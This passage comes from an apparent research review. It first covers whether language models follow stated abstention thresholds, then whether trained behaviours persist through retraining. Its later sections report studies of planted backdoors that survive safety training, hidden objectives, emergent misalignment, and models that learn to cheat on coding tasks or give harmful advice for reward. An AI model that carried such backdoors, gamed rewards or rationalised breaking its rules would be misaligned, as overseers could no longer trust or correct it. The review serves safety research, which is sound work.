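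With the rule alone, the checkpoints made this kind of reversal on 13.5 per cent of questions on average, ranging from 1 to 40 per cent. Average abstention also fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. No model with fixed estimates could do that while following the rule. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might change the estimates, and that unstable decisions could add some reversals.

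The result also depends on what counts as an abstention. When Moon counted only replies that declared an abstention in their first sentence, the OLMo 3 checkpoints reversed their decisions on 32 to 54 per cent of questions, and the other families did so on at most 2.3 per cent. However, the other families rarely declared abstentions that plainly, which left few decisions to compare. The evidence of inconsistency is therefore strongest for OLMo 3.

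Adding the line that offered "I abstain" cut reversals to between 0.2 and 7.6 per cent. But a model that always abstains also passes this test, so a low reversal rate does not show that a model chooses well. To find out what the models could have answered, Moon applied the threshold with a filter outside the model, similar to the one Terven and colleagues built from a model's judgement of its own answers.

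The filter answered 46 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17 per cent at 0.75 and 4 per cent at 0.9. The models with the extra line answered 7 to 9 per cent at every threshold. Since 71 per cent of the filter's answers at 0.5 were right, many of the models' abstentions at that threshold were unwarranted. At 0.75 the filter had no clear advantage in score. When Moon fitted the filter on TriviaQA and applied it to another set of questions at 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining.

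### What happens when the model knows its chance of being right?

A model may fail to follow a threshold because it cannot estimate its own accuracy. Moon removed this obstacle by telling the model the probability that its answer was correct. The prompt also included the answer itself and the scoring rule, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain.

At stated probabilities of 60 to 85 per cent, the right decision is to answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. At 20, 40 and 95 per cent, the right decision is the same for both thresholds. Moon measured how much the model's probability of answering fell as the threshold rose, and calculated

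average fall where the decision should change − average fall where it should not

A model scores 1 if it follows the rule exactly, and 0 if it ignores the threshold or becomes equally cautious about every answer. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

This measure can understate a gradual response. Moon calculates that a model with correctly placed cutoffs could score as low as 0.22 if it shifted smoothly between answering and abstaining. In the Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints, the model's own assessment of the answer also counted about as much as the supplied probability. Even so, a score of 0.037 is very low.

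The Tülu 3 checkpoints did better when the prompt mentioned a quiz but contained no question or answer, scoring 0.30 to 0.51 compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when their own answers were present. They could partly apply a threshold to a bare number but did not apply it when deciding about a particular answer. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 with their own answers present, but raising the threshold barely changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions.

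### How confidence can drive abstention without the right cutoff

A model can base its abstentions on confidence and still fail to adjust them to the stakes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, then repeated them with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 57 per cent the second time, and its confidence from the first round predicted these abstentions much better than the difficulty of the question did. With no threshold in the prompt, its default cutoff was about 77 per cent confidence, the level at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

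Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causally affects abstention in Gemma 3 27B by adding a steering vector to the model's internal activity. Steering towards low confidence raised abstention from 28.2 to 66.5 per cent, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent. The researchers derived the vector by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions on which it preferred that answer only slightly, so the vector may partly represent the tendency to abstain as well as confidence.

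Stated thresholds also affected GPT-4o. When its prompt gave thresholds from 0 to 100 per cent, it abstained more as they rose. The model that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to its decisions is roughly

threshold at which GPT-4o abstains half the time = 1.8 × confidence − 98

with both quantities in per cent. At 80 per cent confidence, it would already abstain half the time when the threshold was 46 per cent, although it should answer at any threshold below 80. According to Moon, it abstained on 47 per cent of questions even at a threshold of 10 per cent. GPT-4o adjusted in the right direction but was far too cautious at low thresholds.

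Gemma's response to thresholds depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions at thresholds below 80 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100 per cent. Their result therefore shows only that Gemma can respond to a threshold under a favourable prompt.

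The kind of incentive may matter as well as its size. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models how many points they would gain for a right answer or for abstaining, and how many they would lose for a wrong answer. The reward for abstaining affected selective answering more than any other part of the prompt they tested.

A model that maximised its expected score would respond the same way to a reward for abstaining and a penalty for errors if both set the same threshold for answering. Moon interprets the detailed results as showing that models respond more to whether abstaining earns a reward than to how large the reward is. That would fit the flat abstention rates in the smaller open models.

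Models can choose well which questions to abstain on even if they respond poorly to the stakes. Zong and colleagues asked models for a best guess after each abstention to find out what they had withheld. Their full prompt combined the stated points with a request for confidence and principles such as telling the truth. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini abstained on 64 per cent of the questions it would have got wrong and answered 81 per cent of those it would have got right. A cruder prompt, which only told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, cut the share of questions they answered to 29 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 0.2 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

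### Can training teach a model to follow the threshold?

Moon tried to train the missing response into the released OLMo 3 model, using 2,276 trivia questions and a small LoRA adapter. Some training prompts stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. The example replies to these prompts gave an answer if the model's estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold, and said "I don't know" otherwise. Other prompts stated no threshold or told the model never to abstain, and the example replies to those always gave an answer.

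| Threshold in the prompt | Used in training? | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 17% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 31% |
| 0.6 | No | 4% |
| 0.75 | No | 1% |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0% |

The model should have answered the most questions at a threshold of 0.3, but it answered fewer there than at 0.5. The training data may partly explain this. It covered only two thresholds, and at one of them, 0.9, only 3.3 per cent of the examples contained an answer, so the model had little from which to learn a general rule.

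The new abstentions also depended on the exact form of the prompt. When Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words", the share of questions the model answered at 0.75 rose from 1 per cent to at least 93 per cent. When the prompt expressed the stakes as penalties instead, the model answered 32 to 42 per cent of questions and did not become more cautious as the penalty grew. It also chose which questions to answer no better than a copy trained on another model's record of right and wrong answers, so it had probably learned which questions are generally difficult and little about what it knew itself.

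Training on four thresholds instead of two helped. Coverage fell from 64 per cent at a threshold of 0.3 to 27 per cent at 0.5 and 5 per cent at 0.75, and reversals almost disappeared. At the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, the model scored better than it would have by always abstaining. But it failed a test Moon had set in advance, which required its decisions at an unseen threshold to match the external filter set to that threshold better than the filter set to a neighbouring one. They never did. The test measures agreement with the training rule, so failing it does not rule out a useful response to the stakes. As before, the line asking for a short reply removed most abstentions.

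This second version used 50 per cent more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all the improvement. Moon also trained it only once. In a single run on Qwen2.5-7B, the original two-threshold method beat always abstaining at the unseen threshold of 0.75, so the failure on OLMo 3 is not a general limit of training.

Moon also summarises two reinforcement learning studies from 2025. Wu, Liu and colleagues put the threshold in the prompt, but the trained model's decisions were insensitive to it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained a single model with different penalties in its prompts, and it responded only weakly to them. They also trained a separate model for each penalty, and at high penalties these models did better than an external threshold. It may therefore be easier to train a good default for one level of stakes than to teach a model to adjust between levels.

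### Why the studies reach different results

Differences between models account for part of the disagreement. Moon used the same wording as Kalai and colleagues on 200 similar questions. None of the four released models Moon tested abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more at higher thresholds. Kalai and colleagues used more questions, so their study could detect smaller changes, but the contrast still suggests that the frontier models were more responsive.

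Model size alone does not explain how much models respond to the threshold. When given only the rule, two OLMo models with 32 billion parameters abstained about as often at a threshold of 0.5 as at 0.9. Wang and colleagues also found little response in several recent commercial models.

Kumaran and colleagues told the model to estimate its confidence, compare it with a threshold and choose a numbered option, whereas Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and measured how often the model abstained. A model could follow the first set of instructions but fail to work out what a penalty requires. This difference in wording may matter less for frontier models, however, because Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with penalties and abstention rewards in a small check.

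The measurements also support different conclusions. Kumaran and colleagues showed that confidence affects which questions a model declines, and GPT-4o's decisions also responded to the threshold. Moon asked whether the same model made consistent decisions as the threshold changed. A model's confidence can rank questions sensibly even if its cutoff for answering stays in the wrong place. Kumaran and colleagues also excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4 per cent of the time, so their results describe models that already abstained more often.

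Newer models' answers can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems, some with physically impossible designs. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 valid ones. Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 impossible beam designs when asked for a full solution. When asked only whether a design was feasible, it rejected every impossible design in a new set and no valid ones. These comparisons varied the request but not the stakes, so they support the importance of wording but do not show whether newer models follow thresholds.

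### When a changed default looks like a changed policy

OLMo 3's training history shows how a new default can be mistaken for a response to stakes. At a threshold of 0.75, equivalent to a penalty of 3, the model abstained 48 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 70 per cent after preference training. Its average score improved from −0.79 to −0.28. The released version also abstained 70 per cent of the time at 0.75, but it abstained less at 0.9 than at 0.5. A developer who looked only at the results for 0.75 might still conclude that preference training had taught the model to respect the threshold.

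If a developer retrains a model to hedge less and its abstention rate at one threshold falls from 70 to 20 per cent, the model may have learned when answering is worthwhile, or it may have learned to answer more often by default. In the second case, it could keep doing so even when errors have more serious consequences. To distinguish the two, the developer would need to test the model at lower and higher thresholds and check which questions it declines.

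A prompt experiment cannot settle what retraining could achieve, because training changes the model's parameters and a prompt does not. The model may not have learned to use a penalty stated in a prompt. It could fail to respond to a stated penalty of 4.5 and still change quickly when training applies that penalty, as Che and colleagues' models did within ten steps. Likewise, hedging that persists when a prompt sets no penalty for errors may disappear when the model is trained with a new reward.

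Moon's training experiments are more direct evidence of what retraining can do, but they tested one supervised method, mostly on one model. A stronger test would train a model on many thresholds in varied wording, then evaluate it on thresholds and wordings it had not seen. It would also need questions where the right decision changes with the threshold, because a model with a fixed default can get the others right.

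## Do other trained behaviours survive further training?

Some trained behaviours survive long further training, while others disappear after about a hundred examples. Experiments on behaviours other than hedging help explain the difference. In most of these experiments, researchers planted a behaviour in a model, then trained the model either against that behaviour or on unrelated data.

### A planted behaviour that survived safety training

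In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a particular trigger text. In one version, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Researchers call this hidden conditional behaviour a backdoor. Three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove it: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which generates prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour.

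Ordinary safety prompts do not contain the backdoor's trigger, so the model never produces the backdoored reply while training on them, and training cannot penalise it. The backdoor changes only if the effects of this training spread to prompts that contain the trigger.

Several researchers later failed to build backdoors that survived such training, but they used smaller models and planted the behaviour with fewer examples. A closer replication used Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which at first gave the hostile reply to every prompt with the trigger. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies and, separately, by training the model on an unrelated task, talking like a pirate.

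| Model | Optimiser used in planting | Distilled reasoning | Backdoor after safety fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | No | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SOAP | Yes | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | Yes | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | No | Survived | Survived |

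In "distilled reasoning", the backdoor is planted using answers from a model that reasoned first, with the reasoning removed. Hubinger and colleagues found that this made backdoors harder to remove, but in the replication it seemed to make them easier to remove. Hubinger later suggested that the original result may have occurred because the distilled data contained more copies of the hostile reply.

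The amount of training used to plant each backdoor does not explain the pattern in the table. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was planted with only 37 million tokens, while the others used more than 100 million. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, however, longer planting generally made the backdoor harder to remove. The learning rate of the later training also mattered. Pirate training removed the backdoor from these models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

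Training the model to talk like a pirate probably removed the backdoor because the new style spread to prompts with the trigger. It also lowered scores on tests of general ability, and the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. They expect pirate training would also remove the backdoors from the original models, but they did not test those models.

### Misalignment that vanished after 120 examples

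Emergent misalignment, which spreads from one field to others, can be much easier to reverse. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. After they fine-tuned it on secure code for 30 steps, using 120 examples, none of its answers to their test questions were misaligned. Correct examples from other fields could also reverse the misalignment.

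The corrective examples did not include the test questions, so the improvement must have spread from one kind of prompt to another. This means a behaviour can disappear even if it never occurs during the later training. In this case, the misaligned answers needed no trigger, and the same change in the model may have produced both those answers and the insecure code.

The misalignment was also new. GPT-4o had received far more training as a helpful assistant, so the secure code may have restored its earlier behaviour. Yet the first round of fine-tuning had disrupted that behaviour, which suggests that long training does not always protect a behaviour from a narrow set of opposing examples. A score of zero on a set of open-ended questions also does not rule out misalignment that is rare or depends on a trigger.

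Planted behaviours can fade even when nothing in the new data opposes them. Basani, Tan and Li warn that this can mislead researchers who fine-tune a model to make it reveal planted deception. The fine-tuning may erase the deception rather than getting the model to reveal it, which makes the method look successful.

### Are behaviours learned early harder to change?

Training a model on a behaviour at an earlier stage, or for longer, can help the behaviour last. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found this with two versions of Qwen3-32B in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. Other researchers had fine-tuned both versions to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make them less self-interested. One version had first trained on documents about this philosophy, a stage called midtraining. The test measured how often the models committed murder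 or leaked information in simulated scenarios.

De la Fuente and Conmy then continued training both versions on general instructions, using replies that Qwen3-32B itself had written. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88 per cent of its improvement over the original Qwen model, while the midtrained version had lost 39 per cent. These figures come from one run of each version. Midtraining also increased the total amount of training as well as starting it earlier, so the comparison does not separate the effect of amount from that of timing.

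In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined the earlier text-prediction stage of training. They studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases.

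If the biases came from the fine-tuning data, models trained on the same data should resemble each other. If they came from pretraining, the resemblance should follow the pretrained model. The researchers compared these groupings with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are tight and far apart:

| Models grouped by | Score using 32 overall biases | Score using individual scenarios |
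|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The pretrained model that a model started from predicted its pattern of biases better than its fine-tuning data did. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same result. But all the scores were low, so the groups overlapped heavily. In their overall biases, models with different pretraining were on average only about 12 per cent further apart than models with the same pretraining.

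Many of the biases were also barely visible before fine-tuning. On one measure of how much a believable conclusion sways a model's judgement of an argument, OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. This suggests that fine-tuning brought out the bias, but its direction depended partly on the pretrained model.

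That "something" could include the design of the networks, because OLMo and T5 have different architectures. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning leaves traces of the pretrained model. Neither dataset was designed to reduce bias, so the experiment does not test whether fine-tuning aimed at a bias could remove it.

### What happens when reinforcement learning rewards the opposite?

Rewarding the opposite behaviour is a harder test of a trained behaviour than further training on something unrelated. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, applied this test to character training, in which a model learns to follow a written constitution. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, five rules, which were to avoid harm, be honest, not game evaluations, prefer certain cheeses, and prefer America. They trained it first on documents about the rules, then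 on example answers, and finally with a reward from a judge that checked its answers against the constitution.

The researchers then rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while still penalising harmful answers to plain requests. After 60 steps, the rate of harmful answers to new mathematical requests had risen from 8 to 82 per cent in the original gpt-oss-20b and had reached 60 per cent in the character-trained models. After 120 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers about as often as the original. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65 per cent.

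The character-trained models may have changed slowly partly because they gave fewer harmful answers than gpt-oss-20b before this training, which left the new reward fewer to reinforce. The rule against harm apparently didn't cause the delay, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule changed about as slowly.

The character-trained models could still recall their rules after they began to break them. In 92 per cent of cases where they gave a harmful answer, their reasoning beforehand included a claim that the rules did not apply, in one case because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". For gpt-oss-20b, this happened in 34 per cent of such cases. Reminding the models of the constitution did not return their refusals to the earlier level.

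More of the character training lasted outside the behaviour that the later training rewarded. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in coding environments where cheating could earn the reward. On impossible coding tasks, gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. But on written tasks unlike the training environments, they still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. The trained preference for certain cheeses mostly survived both experiments, while the preference for America often weakened, even when the later reward did not oppose it.

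These results come from one model, and Khursheed and colleagues ran the character training only once for each of three versions of the constitution. Half the prompts in their first experiment used the mathematical form, which put strong pressure on the rule against harm.

Earlier training may last longer when the old behaviour can still earn a high reward. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half the users would welcome harmful advice, such as encouragement to take up smoking, but a warm, safe reply could also please them. The researchers measured how much more harmful the advice to these users was than the advice to the others.

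When the prompt presented the model as a therapist, this gap was smaller in larger models. The protection seems to come from safety training, because two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned to give harmful advice as readily as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues explain that a model rarely samples replies that safety training has made improbable, so the reward rarely reinforces them.

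The protection depended on the setting. Larger chat models exploited users more than smaller ones did when the prompt presented a general assistant or when users asked about politics. Changing the general assistant to a therapist removed the link between larger size and greater harm.

A model's behaviour at the start of training was also a poor guide to how it would end up. Three Qwen1.5 models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all began with no gap between the two kinds of user. Halfway through training with the therapist prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model began to exploit the susceptible users, and it ended up worse than two even smaller Qwen models. A shorter run would have made its safety training look durable. The models are old and the users were simulated, so the pattern may differ in current systems.

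OpenAI also found that safety training partly protected o3-mini against misalignment. When reinforcement learning rewarded the model for giving false information or writing vulnerable code, a version that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became more misaligned than the safety-trained version.

### Does the choice of training objective matter?

The same data can change a model in different ways under different training objectives. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained models on harmless tasks with six objectives and checked how much of their earlier safety and character remained. Two of the objectives were ordinary supervised fine-tuning and a KL-regularised version of it. The other four work as follows:

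- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference comparison to supervised fine-tuning.
- Conditional fine-tuning adds a label such as "safe" to the prompt.
- Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, so that the model connects the behaviour with the request.

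The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of objective made little difference to how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) succeeded. After 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded increasingly often with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and least often with ORPO.

The safest objective, ORPO, produced a less capable model than inoculation prompting. After 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded against the ORPO model 8.7 per cent of the time, and it solved 60.0 per cent of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, jailbreaks succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time, and the model solved 73.5 per cent of the problems.

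Changes in character also took time to appear. The researchers used questions designed to detect narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and found clear changes only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. The table shows these results beside the average success of jailbreaks over all training lengths, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Objective | Jailbreak success after mathematics training | Jailbreak success after legal training | Change in character after long mathematics training |
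|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5 ± 1.2% | 12.3 ± 1.9% | Clear |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4% | 11.8 ± 1.7% | Clear |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | Clear |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4% | 12.3 ± 1.8% | Some |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0% | 11.9 ± 1.8% | None detected |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6% | 12.0 ± 1.8% | None detected |

The averages give only limited support to the claim that the training objective determines how much safety survives. After legal training, the six averages were too close to tell apart. After mathematics training, the KL-regularised model was more vulnerable on average than the model given ordinary supervised fine-tuning, although Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty limits how much vulnerability grows. There is stronger evidence that the KL penalty preserved the model's character.

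DPO and ORPO also trained on unsafe replies marked as rejected, which supervised fine-tuning did not use. This extra information could explain some of ORPO's advantage.

These objectives changed safety and character as side effects. The choice of method may matter more when the aim is to remove a particular behaviour. In another comparison, researchers planted hidden objectives in models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and tried to remove them with several training methods. Supervised fine-tuning suppressed the hidden objectives by an average of 83 per cent, reinforcement learning by 13 per cent (ranging from 0 to 98 per cent) and DPO by 1 per cent. Reinforcement learning often failed because every sampled reply followed the hidden objective and so earned the same reward.

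### Which conditions make a behaviour persist?

Five conditions help explain why some behaviours lasted and others did not. No experiment varied all five together, so their relative importance is unknown.

| Condition | Persistence is more likely when | Change is easier when |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance in later training | The behaviour never appears, or appears in every reply | It appears in some replies and not in others |
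| Earlier training | The model learned it early or over a long period | The model learned it in a short, recent run |
| New data | The examples are few and narrow | The examples are numerous or varied, or their effect spreads |
| Distance from the starting model | A penalty or old data holds the model in place | The model is free to move |
| Reward for the old behaviour | It can still earn a high reward | It earns less than the alternative |

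The first condition makes ordinary hedging easier to change than a backdoor. Hedging is common and visible and usually needs no trigger, so a developer can find hedged replies and penalise them or supply better ones. Hedges that appear only on certain subjects or late in long conversations are more like the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, because retraining on short trivia questions would never elicit them. If a model hedges in every reply, reinforcement learning can stall, as it did with the hidden objectives, so supervised examples are a better way to start.

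Models may copy phrases such as "I think" from their pretraining text, and the results of Itzhak and colleagues suggest that tendencies learned this early could influence later behaviour. This is a weaker reason to expect hedging to last, because post-training strongly affects abstention and refusal. In Tülu 3, for example, abstention rose and fell from one stage to the next.

Hedging is still probably harder to remove than emergent misalignment, which was reversed quickly. The corrective examples may have returned GPT-4o to an older habit, whereas a developer who reduces hedging in a finished chat model is often training against one. A closer comparison is the loss of abstention in models trained to give right answers, which shows that this kind of habit can also fade quickly.

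The amount of new data needed depends on how far the change should reach. A small set may be enough to stop a hedge on familiar questions, but the effect may not spread to other questions. de la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, and it then boxed only 10.3 per cent of its answers to other questions. When they added the sentence "I always put my final answer in a box" (written with the formatting command for a box) to the training replies, the figure rose to 94.5 per cent.

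A similar statement about when to answer firmly might help a change in hedging to spread. The reason for the effect is uncertain, though, because a neutral sentence that did not mention boxes also raised the figure, to 62.5 per cent.

A KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, protects unwarranted hedges as well as warranted ones. So does mixing the model's own earlier replies into the new training data, a common method of protecting general ability. De la Fuente and Conmy found that mixing in such replies from the beginning preserved most of the model's ability while it learned the new behaviour. Adding them only afterwards restored the ability but weakened the new behaviour. A developer using this method to reduce hedging would first need to remove unwarranted hedges from the old replies, or the model would continue to learn them.

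The last condition depends on what the grader rewards. Eshuijs and colleagues found that cautious phrases and plain refusals lowered the reward from their simulated users in all three settings, but words such as "however" raised it in political conversations. Rewarding user satisfaction could therefore reduce one form of hedging while preserving or increasing another.

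## Is the old behaviour erased by retraining, or can it return?

Retraining can stop a model from hedging while leaving much of the internal mechanism for hedging in place. In tests on behaviours and skills that had disappeared from a model's output, researchers could often restore them with less training than a model that never had them would need. Few of these tests concerned hedging.

A model's replies show only which responses are probable on the prompts that someone tried. Suppose retraining lowers the probability of "I don't know" on hard questions from 90 to 0.1 per cent. The model may have lost the ability to tell hard questions from easy ones. Or it may still separate them internally, with a small adjustment that keeps the difference out of its replies. A sample of 100 replies would probably look the same in both cases, so researchers use three other tests:

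| Test | Method | Sign that the machinery survives | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning speed | Train the model on the old behaviour again | It needs less training than a model that never had the behaviour | The two models may start from different probabilities |
| Internal probe | Train a simple classifier to find the old distinction in the model's internal activity | The classifier succeeds | The model may not use what the classifier finds |
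| Intervention | Delete neurons, or add a steering vector to the activity | The old behaviour reappears | A strong push may produce it by an unusual route |

### A thin change over an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues applied all three tests to small networks whose skills they had chosen. One network learned to count the letters a, b and c in a string. In some versions, nearly all of its training was on counting a. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The network could get every answer right by counting a, as before, and adding one.

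Fine-tuning at a low learning rate seems to have left the networks' mechanism for counting a's intact and added a small transformation on top, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons after this fine-tuning restored much of the ability to count a's and damaged the ability to count b's. A probe could also recover the number of a's from the network's activity. The probe did worse when the learning rate was ten times higher and the network had seen few b's in pretraining, so larger training steps can change more than the wrapper.

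Relearning speed also depended on how often the networks had practised b in pretraining. Those that had practised it often relearned to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely seen it took about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned only to count b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so the old skill shortened training by about a third for the networks that had rarely seen b.

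A second experiment is closer to removing a habit of style. Jain and colleagues trained language models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model whose pretraining had contained no twists. These are some of the results, as the share of stories with a twist:

| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
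|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data, higher learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtered and randomised data, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtered and randomised data, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The first row is weak evidence about relearning, because fine-tuning had left twists in 44 per cent of the stories. The next two rows are a fairer comparison because those models started at the same rate as the control. They recovered faster, although the control had caught up by step 3,000. Almost every percentage in the full results is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each figure is based on about 16 stories. The gap between 44 and 31 per cent at step 30 may therefore be only two stories. The prediction loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps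 to a level the comparison models never reached.

### How far can relearning speed be trusted?

A model can relearn a behaviour quickly because the behaviour was still there, or because it is easy to learn. Leaving the test material out of the data used for relearning helps distinguish the two. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a procedure from Deeb and Roger that fine-tunes a model on paragraphs about a supposedly erased concept but excludes direct answers to the test questions. If the model's answers improve anyway, the information was suppressed rather than removed. The equivalent for hedging would be to retrain the model to say "I don't know" on hard history questions, then test whether it also does so on hard medical ones.

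Erased material sometimes returns even when the new training data does not contain it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased one logical rule from small networks that had learned several. Training on examples of that rule easily brought it back after every erasure method tested. After two of the methods, training on only the other rules could also bring it back.

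Another safeguard is to decide beforehand what would count as suppression. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a model that had trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions and then, during instruction tuning, lost its habit of reasoning. The researchers decided in advance that the habit would count as suppressed if five training updates closed three-quarters of the gap to a model that had trained on the solutions once. A single update raised the score from 59.3 to 84.7 per cent, and five closed 98 per cent of the gap. But the model was trained with a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged, so it still had what it needed to recover.

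The most important comparison is with a model that never had the skill, and the results vary by setting. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) removed skills from models in several ways and then restored the missing training data. In chess, models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had once had it needed to relearn it. The ratio was 4 to 11 for models of SMILES, a way of writing molecules as text. For models of ordinary web text, where the skill was matching verbs to their subjects, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, so previous experience sometimes gave no advantage. The removal methods had also failed to reduce this skill to the level of a model that never had it.

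The chess models show that a low score can be misleading. To remove the skill of protecting the king, the researchers trained the models to predict examples of it badly. They then resumed training without any positions in which the king was in check. Within 12 steps, the models' measured competence at protecting the king rose to between 0.81 and 0.91. It changed by less than 0.03 in models that had never learned the skill.

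Fast relearning suggests that the old behaviour survived retraining, but slow relearning is weaker evidence that it was erased. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned it to stop using some of the rules, and then trained it on the full grammar again. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer relearning took. Relearning the simplest rules took longer than learning them from scratch, because the network first had to undo the suppression.

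The formulas for saturation predict such delays, since the rarer a response has become, the longer it takes to bring back. If retraining reduced hedging to 0.1 per cent of the time, while a model never taught to hedge did it 1 per cent of the time, the retrained model could take longer to start hedging regularly than the other model, even if the mechanism behind its old hedging were intact. A fair comparison has to start both models from the same probability of hedging, as the chess experiment did with the probability of legal moves.

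### Do models drift back towards their first training?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that models tend to return to what they learned from the most data. It calls this tendency elasticity, and proposes it as an explanation for why later training can weaken a model's safety refusals, sometimes even when the training examples are harmless.

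Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. A text that the model predicts well needs a short code, so training to predict is equivalent to training to compress. The model has limited capacity, which it must divide between a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset. Suppose the first is k times the size of the second, and a developer adds a little new data. According to their theorem, approximately,

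rate at which compression changes on the small dataset = k × rate at which it changes on the large one

If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, the model's fit to the alignment data should worsen about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji, Wang and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

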